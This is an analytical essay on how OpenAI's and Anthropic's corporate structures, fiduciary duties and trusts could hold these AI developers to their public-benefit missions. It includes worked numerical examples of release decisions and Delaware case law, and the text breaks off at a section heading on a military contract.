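# Governance safeguards for companies that aim to build AI that outperforms humans

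## What these companies say they are building, and how they are organised

OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, develop and sell access to large AI models, the software behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both state in their founding documents that their work should benefit humanity. Governance safeguards are the arrangements that could hold a company to such a promise when keeping it costs money. They determine who sits on the board, whom the directors legally serve, how much an investor may earn, and who can go to court. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recalls that such questions seemed obscure until November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later.

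### The goal, the mission and the business

OpenAI set out its aims in its Charter, a one-page statement of principles from April 2018. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, wrote most of it. In the Charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition compares systems with people at paid work, regardless of whether the systems are conscious or how they function inside. The word "autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, and "most" rules out a system that only beats people at chess. Counting work by occupations, hours or wages would give different answers about what "most" means. OpenAI does not specify which to use in the Charter, so people could disagree for years about whether a given system qualifies.

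OpenAI has not always used this wording. An older page on its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which would be even harder to test. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission without defining AGI or mentioning the Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new text as a shift from the future towards the present.

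OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its Charter treats building AGI as a separate goal. OpenAI will try to build AGI itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve that benefit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a podcast in 2019 that the company's "goal isn't to be the ones to build it" (quoted by the legal scholar Frazier in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, 2025). An early news report, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), confused the goal with the mission by describing the development of AGI as OpenAI's new mission.

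Earning money was a low priority for OpenAI in 2019. Its new commercial arm had around 100 employees and worked on technology rather than products, and it hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI (OpenAI, 2019). It ended up releasing products first. OpenAI's leaders now present the business as serving the mission. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, argued that the more the company succeeds, the more money its nonprofit parent has for philanthropy. At the end of 2025, the parent held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, 2026). Taylor's argument holds for philanthropy, but it does not address the case where the profitable product is itself dangerous.

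If a careful rival were about to reach AGI first, OpenAI's mission might require it to stop competing and help the rival, as it promises in its Charter. But the goal of building AGI and the interests of the business would both favour continuing to compete.

Anthropic's founding documents use the term "advanced AI" where OpenAI uses AGI, although OpenAI has counted Anthropic among the other "AGI labs". The software developer Willison (2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company. In 2021 the stated purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement"; later versions replace this phrase with "long term benefit". On a plain reading, the stated purpose combines the goal and the mission, since Anthropic serves its purpose by building AI responsibly,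 and it does not provide for the possibility that somebody else might do so better.

OpenAI has also changed its mission statement. The version in its tax filing for 2024 omits the word "safely", which was in the previous year's version, according to a scholar of nonprofit accountability writing in Mint (*OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*).

### The legal vocabulary

A corporation's *board* of directors chooses the chief executive and oversees the management. In an ordinary company, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, as Anthropic pointed out when it explained why it wanted a different arrangement. Directors are also often paid partly in shares. The stockholders' rights and the pay in shares both push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

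Directors owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act for a named beneficiary or purpose and not for themselves. A director who steers a contract to his own firm, for example, breaches this duty. The beneficiary or purpose matters here because a director who owes the duty to investors may have to decide the same case differently from one who owes it to a charitable purpose.

A *nonprofit* has no owners. It may earn money, but it must spend any surplus on the purpose in its founding document and cannot pay it out as profit. In exchange, it receives benefits such as tax exemption. Frazier describes OpenAI as having, in effect, a contract with California and Delaware to keep to its mission.

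A nonprofit has no owners and cannot sell stakes to investors, but it can control a company that can, called a *for-profit subsidiary*. The nonprofit typically keeps control through the right to choose the subsidiary's directors.

A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is also a for-profit company. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit that the company names in its certificate of incorporation. The board decides how much weight to give each interest, and Anthropic has conceded that the form permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to the public.

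In a *trust*, trustees hold property for someone else's benefit. The trustees of a *purpose trust* hold it to further a purpose instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, and it holds a single share in Anthropic.

One share can matter because a company may issue several *share classes*, each with its own rights to money and votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Anthropic's five. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each and a claim on the company's earnings. The trust's Class T share has no economic value but lets the trust elect a majority of the board. Another single share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Holders of Class A shares could therefore own all the economic value in the company and still lose any general vote on which the founders agreed. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes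 this as the difference between owning a company and controlling its decisions.

### Eleven years in outline

- **December 2015.** Altman, Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) announced pledges of $1 billion. Its donations as a nonprofit came to $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees.
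- **March 2019.** OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, put it under the nonprofit's board, and set a ceiling on what investors could earn from it.
- **2021.** Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts.
- **2023.** Anthropic launched Claude and announced its trust. In November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him.
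- **2025.** OpenAI had been exploring a plan to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May, and in October, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the Group's directors and received a 26% stake, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out.
- **November 2026.** Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to other companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI company on a stock exchange, and mentions reports that OpenAI may follow in 2027.

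### Mission accountability

A developer has mission accountability when people with no stake in its profits can demand reasons for a decision and can, on the basis of the mission, change that decision or remove those who made it. These people need a right to an answer and a power that binds the company, such as replacing a director, blocking a release or obtaining a court order. Stockholders of an ordinary company often have both, but they don't meet the definition because they have money at stake. Journalists don't meet it either, because they have no power over the company.

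In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase anyone's profits, used their legal authority to dismiss Altman. Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity then pressed for his return, and got it within the week. Whether or not the directors were serving the mission well, people with a financial stake in the company prevailed over directors without one. Any account of a safeguard has to consider the possibility that such people will override a board's legal powers.

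Transparency does not by itself make a company accountable. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon commercial opportunities. This is useful to know, but it gives the reader no remedy if Anthropic ought to delay a model and does not. Altman wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", but scrutiny alone does not give people the power to act on what they learn.

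In 2019 OpenAI's leaders said they were committed to the mission "legally and personally". The personal commitment may have been sincere, but it lasts only as long as those leaders stay in their jobs and do not change their minds. A legal commitment can last longer, if somebody is able to enforce it.

Ordinary regulation gives outsiders the power to act, but it applies the same rules to every developer, whatever its founding documents say. A company can obey all of those rules while neglecting its own mission. An attorney general who supervises a charity is responsible for holding that charity to the purpose it chose.

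### Two lists of safeguards

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI's "unusual structure" kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he named the features he meant. Two years later, when OpenAI was planning to remove the nonprofit's control, Not for Private Gain quoted this testimony to the attorneys general of California and Delaware and added a list of six safeguards that its signers believed the plan put at stake.

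| Subject | Altman, May 2023 | Not for Private Gain, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control and priority | The nonprofit fully controls the for-profit subsidiary | Profit motives rank below the charitable purpose |
| Directors' duty | Directors must further the mission; humanity is the principal beneficiary | Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the charitable purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce |
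| Profits | Binding commitments cap the profits of investors and employees; the nonprofit keeps the rest | Investors' profits have a cap; the nonprofit owns everything above it |
| Board | Independent directors form a majority and hold no equity in OpenAI | OpenAI commits itself to a majority of independent directors |
| AGI | The nonprofit governs AGI technologies | AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit |
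| A rival close to AGI | Not among the features quoted | OpenAI keeps the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist |

The lists overlap heavily. The signers wanted to show that they were defending arrangements OpenAI's own chief executive had recommended to legislators. They added enforcement by public officials and the promise about rivals. After the October 2025 agreements, the group judged in Not for Private Gain's *November update* that the outcome was much better than the original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

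### How capable the systems are now

WGCU reported on the day of Anthropic's flotation that Claude is among the world's most powerful families of AI models and has helped to change online search and software engineering. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Altman's principles of April 2026 treat models' growing skill in cybersecurity as a present concern, and raise the prospect of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI systems doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people believing this prediction. Revenue also does not show whether the Charter's threshold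 is near, because customers may pay for a model that does one task cheaply, while the threshold requires systems that outperform people at most work.

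## The argument that the most capable developers owe the public the most

People ask more of OpenAI and Anthropic than of other companies because of what the two say they are building. Every company affects strangers, but hardly anyone thinks that alone is a reason to put trustees for humanity on its board. The argument for asking more is spread across founders' statements, the 2025 letter to the attorneys general, and Anthropic's explanation of its trust. Put together, it has five premises.

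1. If a developer succeeds, the results will affect people who are neither its owners nor its customers.
2. The worst harms could exceed anything the company could pay.
3. Investors and the public usually want the same thing, but at a few decisive moments their interests part.
4. People inside the company make those decisions before any regulator sees them.
5. A duty owed to the public, enforced by people with no stake in the profits, would change some of those decisions for the better.

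If all five premises hold, a developer that aims to build AI that outperforms humans at most work should have mission accountability, and needs it more as its systems become more capable. A reader can accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion, because only the fifth concerns the remedy.

### People outside the bargain

The premise about outsiders comes from economics. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it observed that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for harm. Economists call such harm an externality. Pollution from a factory is the usual example, and Anthropic added the risks that banks create for the financial system and that weapons manufacturers create for national security. Externalities can also be good, as when educated people benefit those around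 them. Anthropic thinks that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as externalities grow, and that AI's externalities, both good and bad, may be larger than any before.

Altman has made a similar point about wealth. Not for Private Gain quotes him as saying that OpenAI, if it succeeded, might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have that. (In physics, a light cone is everything a signal sent from here could ever reach.) According to The Free Press Journal, he said in September 2026 that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in a single person or company.

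Few people dispute this premise, but it justifies very little by itself. Carmakers and drug companies also affect people who never dealt with them. Governments address those effects through taxes, safety rules and lawsuits, while the companies' directors still serve shareholders.

### Harm too large to pay for

Lawsuits discipline a company only as far as it can pay. If an accident costs more than the company owns, the victims bear the rest. Anthropic accepts that this could happen. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident (both quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

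Investors can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention in its prospectus, so lawyers mention everything. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. This is a reason to discount the strong language in Anthropic's warnings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, instead thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down to sound like a normal company. The statement about insurance deserves more weight than the general warnings because it concerns an existing market and insurers could contradict it.

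People in the industry have also estimated the danger. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risks in 2026, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. These are personal judgements about AI as a whole, and nobody can check them against past cases. A board has to decide whether to release a particular model, and these estimates don't give the risk of doing so.

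### A release decision in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how a limit on what a company can lose creates a conflict of interest. A company worth $500 billion has finished a model, and its testers want a few more months. The delay would cost the company $3 billion in business. Releasing the model now carries a 0.5% chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of harm.

If the accident happens, the courts may award the full $2 trillion, but the shareholders can lose no more than the $500 billion their shares are worth.

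| | Loss if the accident happens | Expected loss (0.5% of that) | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | Release |
| The public | $2 trillion | $10 billion | $3 billion | Wait |

A board that serves only the shareholders releases the model. The public should prefer to wait, even if it counts the company's $3 billion loss as its own.

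Let *p* be the probability of the accident, *H* the harm and *W* the company's worth. The company's expected loss is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*, while the public's is *p* × *H*. As long as *H* is no greater than *W*, the two are equal, and a selfish company makes the choice the public would make. Once *H* exceeds *W*, the public's expected loss is larger by *p* × (*H* − *W*), which is $7.5 billion in this example.

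By the same figures, the public should wait if the chance of the accident is above 0.15% ($3 billion divided by $2 trillion), while the shareholders should wait only if it is above 0.6% ($3 billion divided by $500 billion). Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident finely enough to tell 0.5% from 0.7%, so the people who make the estimate have a lot of discretion, and it matters whether they serve the public or the shareholders.

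Capability matters to the argument because it raises *H*. A weak chatbot can embarrass its maker or mislead a customer, and a company worth billions can pay for the damage, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid may cause more harm than any company could pay for.

However, success also raises *W*. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), four times as much as the company in the example. With $2 trillion in place of $500 billion, the shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, so they too would rather wait and the gap disappears. The argument therefore works only if the possible harm grows faster than the company's value. This is easy to accept for the existential risks in Anthropic's prospectus, since no company is worth enough to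 cover them. For a large but limited disaster, such as a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage, shareholders in a very valuable company may already have enough to lose that they would prefer to wait.

### What the example leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that courts make the company pay for as much of the harm as it can. If victims cannot prove which model helped an attacker, the company loses less than min(*H*, *W*), and the gap appears at much smaller harms. The arithmetic also fits accidents better than it fits Altman's worry about concentrated power, because a company that acquired too much power would gain value from the harm.

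A global catastrophe could harm shareholders personally as well as financially. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, and could lose their lives as well as their shares. This personal risk should make owners more careful than the formula implies. But the harm to each owner and their family would be a tiny part of the total, so an owner acting only out of self-interest would still ignore most of it.

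Insurance could close part of the gap. Suppose the law made the company insure against $500 billion of harm beyond its own worth. A fair premium would be 0.5% of that, or $2.5 billion. The premium and the $2.5 billion the shareholders already expect to lose would bring the cost of release to $5 billion, so the company would wait. It would not buy this insurance by choice, because the insurance covers losses that would otherwise fall on other people. And if Anthropic is right about the insurers' capacity, nobody may be willing to sell enough cover for the worst cases.

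Waiting can also hurt the public, so a duty to the public is not simply a duty to go slowly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei lost his father to a disease that later became curable, and that he cites this to explain why he wants AI to speed up medicine. If the delay in the example cost patients and other users more than $7 billion in lost benefits, on top of the company's $3 billion, the public too should prefer release.

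### A careless company in second place

Ranking developers by capability may not identify the ones that pose the most risk. Capability mostly affects how much harm a model could do, while carelessness affects how likely that harm is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading developer has a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, and a smaller rival with poor security has a 2% chance of causing $300 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion from the leader and $6 billion from the rival. If the rival is worth only $20 billion, its owners also have much less to lose than the leader's.

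A defender of the argument can reply that new dangers usually appear first in the most capable models, before anyone has prepared for them. When a follower reaches the same ability a year later, hospitals, banks and governments have had a year to build defences. This is a good reason to watch the leaders closely, but it does not answer the whole objection. The premises support a duty that grows with the harm a developer could do beyond what its owners stand to lose. Being in the lead is a rough sign of that harm. A careless rival could do more of it than the leader, and the founding documents of OpenAI and Anthropic do not bind that rival.

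### Whether customers already reward safety

Anthropic accepts much of the argument that profit and the public interest are compatible. It wrote in 2023 that in most day-to-day decisions, public benefit and commercial success do not conflict and often help each other, since safety research needs expensive frontier models and sales pay for them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the company's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its founders believe safety and profit "go hand in hand". A bank that buys access to a model, for example, does not want one that leaks its data. Investors also care about safety. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that "model misbehavior" bears on whether these companies can grow at all.

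A reputation for caution can change the decision in the worked example. If it brought in an extra $600 million, waiting would cost $2.4 billion instead of $3 billion. That is slightly less than the shareholders' expected loss, so the company would wait.

But customers mostly pay for visible safety measures that protect them. The bank, as a customer, gains little when the developer stops a stranger from using the model to design a weapon. Reputational damage also cannot raise the shareholders' loss above *W*, because *W* already includes the value of the company's reputation. Concern for reputation is therefore a good safeguard against small, frequent failures but a poor one against a rare disaster that would destroy the company anyway.

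This is why Anthropic says the conflict arises at "key junctures". It expected its trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders test future models for catastrophic risks and do not put being first to market above everything else. OpenAI's founders saw a similar conflict earlier. Not for Private Gain quotes Altman as saying in 2017, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

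In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to own a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Years of good relations with users would not have changed that. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the test for AI companies to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asks whether they will reconsider their models' guardrails as they face Chinese open-source models that will probably answer anything.

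### Decisions that regulators do not see in time

Anthropic said in 2023 that laws and social norms had not caught up with AI. In his principles of April 2026, Altman similarly expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This leaves OpenAI to recognise when such a period has begun.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came at "a real competitive cost". These episodes support the claim that the important decisions happen inside the company. They are also evidence against the claim that such a company will choose profit, since OpenAI says it accepted this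 disadvantage for safety's sake. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is, because outsiders hear about the pauses a company announces but much less about the times its leaders considered a pause and carried on.

A company can also revise the promises it makes to itself. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition was missing. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the commitment, and later that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the company had promised in 2023. Anthropic may have had good reasons for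 the change, but it did not need anyone else's consent to make it.

Many people would conclude that law should provide these safeguards and that company structure is a distraction. Law is made by legislatures and applies to careless developers as well as careful ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei himself now argues that self-regulation is not enough and wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to have the power to block a model.

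This seems right as a view about who should have the final say, but the company's own duties still matter. Until a legislature acts, somebody inside the company decides. Even under a strict law, the company would choose what to train, and its staff would usually be the first to notice a problem. Its directors also influence what the law says. One complaint about OpenAI in Not for Private Gain is that the company lobbied in private against regulation that its leaders supported in public.

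### Whether a duty to the public would change the decision

In the worked example, a duty to the public requires the directors to compare the $3 billion with $10 billion instead of $2.5 billion. If people without a stake enforce that duty, the directors must keep to this comparison even when shareholders would prefer the smaller figure.

Not for Private Gain takes this position most firmly. Under the plan it opposed, only shareholders could have sued over the balance between money and public benefit, and they have a financial reason to favor money. It asked the attorneys general to say who would have recourse if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity.

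Yet they claim less than the general argument needs. In an endnote they accept that a commercial enterprise could, in principle, build AGI responsibly. In their view, OpenAI should keep its public duty because it committed itself to a higher standard and benefited from its charitable status. That reasoning does not apply to a developer that never made such a promise. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's safeguards had not stopped its management from trying to remove those safeguards, and they asked for a board with its own staff, its own budget and prompt answers from management. A legal duty has little effect if the directors do not know what the company is about to release.

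#### Rivals who do not wait

A duty might change one company's decision without changing what happens to the public. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model during the delay. Waiting then prevents only a fifth of the expected $10 billion in harm, or $2 billion, but still costs $3 billion, so directors who cared only about the public would release the model. Altman reasoned similarly in a 2015 email, before OpenAI existed, writing that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic now treats slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together, although Diario TI reports that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

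OpenAI's answer is a set of limits that all developers would share, which Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned with its makers' intentions. They therefore propose two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people such systems become, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive threshold of capability. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

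OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and OpenAI describes it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that did not.

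OpenAI writes that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. That is a stronger statement than most companies would make about their main product, but the proposal gives nobody the power to hold OpenAI to it. To keep such a promise, a company that fears being overtaken would also need to trust its rivals to keep it.

Not for Private Gain answers the point about rivals differently. It argues that a company that wants to win for humanity's sake has to show that humanity would be better off if it won, and it doubts that OpenAI could. It cites reports that OpenAI had made its safety testing less thorough and broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team responsible for AGI's safety. It adds that if the worry is China, OpenAI could help another American developer or the US government instead of racing. This argument works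 against a company that treats every rival as an excuse, but it is weaker when every rival really is more reckless. In that case, a duty to the public may require the company to keep going.

#### Guardians whom nobody elected

Even if the trustees made better decisions than investors, the public did not choose them. Anthropic picked the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the trustees now choose their own successors, much as a hospital's directors do. They must consult the company about appointments. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share for long enough (Morley and colleagues). The agreement does not give the public that power, although the trust exists partly for the public's benefit.

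OpenAI's leaders have accepted the principle behind this objection for years. In 2023 they wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide" the bounds for AI systems, and added that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this (OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*). In the post that accompanied the November 2026 essay, Altman said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), but the essay contains no procedure for making that decision.

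One reply is that nobody elected the shareholders or the chief executive either. Trustees who cannot profit from a release have a better reason than they do to think about the public, although they have no better mandate from it. Judges are often unelected too, but they apply laws that a legislature can change. A private trust lacks the link to voters that a charity has when an attorney general supervises it. Not for Private Gain relied on that link when it objected that OpenAI's technology would no longer be governed by a duty that elected officials could enforce. The lack of a public mandate is therefore a stronger objection to Anthropic's trust than to a nonprofit that public officials can take to court.

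## What directors must put first: mission, balance or profit

Directors need a legal standard for their decisions, no matter who elects them. In the example of the $500 billion company, that standard determines whether they may, or must, give up $3 billion of business to avoid a risk that falls mostly on strangers.

### Four duties

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders, and may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. James McRitchie, a stockholder of Facebook's owner Meta, tried to widen this duty. He argued that directors should consider the economy as a whole, because most investors own shares in many companies and lose money when one company profits by harming the rest of the economy. He proposed starting with companies that have an outsized effect on the economy, which is similar to the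 argument for asking more of leading AI developers. Judge Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). He held that directors owe their duty to stockholders as investors in that one company, even when its business harms others, but added that a company may write a different duty into its certificate of incorporation. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024), some lawyers treat maximising stockholders' wealth as a default that a company can change, and others treat it as compulsory.

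Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, in the subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a PBC's directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit it has named. The section sets no weights for them. Directors meet this duty if they are informed and disinterested and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only holders of enough shares can sue over how directors balance these interests.

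The Court of Chancery applied this section in *Drakes Landing* in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted money from two of its lenders on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that directors must get the best available price when control of a company changes hands. Ordinary companies must follow that rule, so Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's offer. The court dismissed the suit, holding that the rule does not apply to PBC directors because they have other interests to weigh (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). PBC directors may therefore accept less money for stockholders. The ruling leaves open what would count as a failure to balance, because the stockholders complained only about the price and did not argue that the directors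 had neglected anyone else.

A charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set out the terms of OpenAI's restructuring agreed with California, requires the OpenAI Foundation's directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", with loyalty and care. They may still seek money, but only to advance the mission. Directors of an ordinary company, by contrast, may pursue safety only for its benefit to the company's value.

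OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On everything else, they must balance competing interests, like the directors of any other PBC. In September 2026, all of them also sat on the foundation's board, so the same person could owe a duty to the mission at a foundation meeting and a duty to balance interests at a Group meeting.

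The mixed rule is legally untested. The agreement bases it on section 141(a) of the corporation law, which lets a certificate of incorporation change how a board manages the company (the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section). But section 365 requires a PBC's board to balance competing interests and makes no exception for safety. A stockholder who lost money because of a delayed release could argue that a certificate cannot override section 365. A court might answer that the stockholder bought shares under a certificate that contained the rule, and directors who chose to wait would probably pass section 365's lenient test anyway. *Drakes Landing* did not involve such a clause, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* says there is little case law on PBC directors' duties.

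### A release decision under each duty

Suppose a profitable model is ready, the evidence on its safety is incomplete, and a rival will release a similar model next week.

| Duty | Requires | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company: stockholders' long-term value | A judgement about what will be best for stockholders | Release, or delay if an accident could cost the company more than waiting | Delay for the public's sake at the stockholders' expense |
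| PBC: balance of three interests | An informed decision that considers all three interests | Release or delay | Leaving one of the interests out, or a choice that no sensible person would approve |
| Charity: the purpose | The choice that directors believe best serves the purpose | Release, if they believe people will be better off with the model now | Release in order to enrich investors |
| OpenAI Group: mission alone on safety, balance elsewhere | Treating the release as a safety issue and asking only what serves the mission | Release, on the same condition as for the charity | Counting the stockholders' lost revenue |

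None of the four duties automatically stops the release, and the ordinary duty does not force it. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overrule directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. Directors of an ordinary company can usually delay the release if they give a plausible business reason, such as the damage an accident would do to sales.

On the earlier figures, waiting costs the company $3 billion and an accident would do $2 trillion of harm. Suppose that waiting also costs users $1 billion in lost benefits. Directors who serve only the stockholders should still wait only if the chance of an accident is above 0.6%. The threshold is 0.2% ($4 billion divided by $2 trillion) for directors who count every cost to everyone, and 0.05% ($1 billion divided by $2 trillion) for directors who count only the mission and so leave out the company's $3 billion. A PBC's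 directors could defend almost any threshold between 0.05% and 0.6%, depending on how they weigh each interest.

The mission-only threshold may be too strict. If the chance of an accident is 0.1%, the expected harm is $2 billion, while waiting costs the company and its users a combined $4 billion. Directors who consider only the mission will still wait, and someone who cares about everybody's welfare, including that of stockholders, could reasonably object. The best defence of the strict threshold is that the 0.1% estimate comes from people inside the company, who have reasons to keep it low.

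The rule excludes stockholders' financial interests and makes no exception for the foundation, which is itself a stockholder. Bret Taylor argues that OpenAI's success pays for philanthropy, and with the foundation's 26% stake, about $780 million of the $3 billion loss would fall on a charity. Under the rule, directors still could not count that loss.

Another argument for counting money is harder to exclude because it does not rely on the stockholders' interests. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California that the company's ability to ensure beneficial AGI would suffer if it could not compete with better-funded companies. A director could reason in the same way about a rival launching next week: losing customers would leave less money for research, and therefore less influence over how AGI turns out, so the mission favours release. This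 argument is weak against a delay of a few weeks, which a company of OpenAI's size can survive. But directors could repeat it at every release, and a company that always came second might lose its influence. The mission-only rule therefore stops directors from pursuing money for its own sake, but still lets them argue that the mission depends on it.

### What counts as "safety and security"

Someone must also decide which issues the mixed rule covers. The agreement with California does not define "safety and security", but it counts every decision of the Safety and Security Committee, the foundation's committee that can halt a release, as a safety and security issue. It describes the committee's work as overseeing safety and security processes in the development and deployment of models. This is partly circular, because the committee's remit is safety and security, and whatever the committee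 decides counts as safety and security. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the committee's powers, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, and suggested that the company publish the relevant part of its contract with the foundation.

On a narrow reading, the phrase covers testing, safeguards, protection against theft or intrusion, and the decision to release. On a broad reading, it covers any decision that noticeably changes the chance of serious harm. The broad reading fits the rule's purpose, but it could include hiring, pricing and fundraising, leaving few decisions to the balancing duty. The narrow reading is easier to apply but leaves some important decisions to that duty.

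#### A military contract

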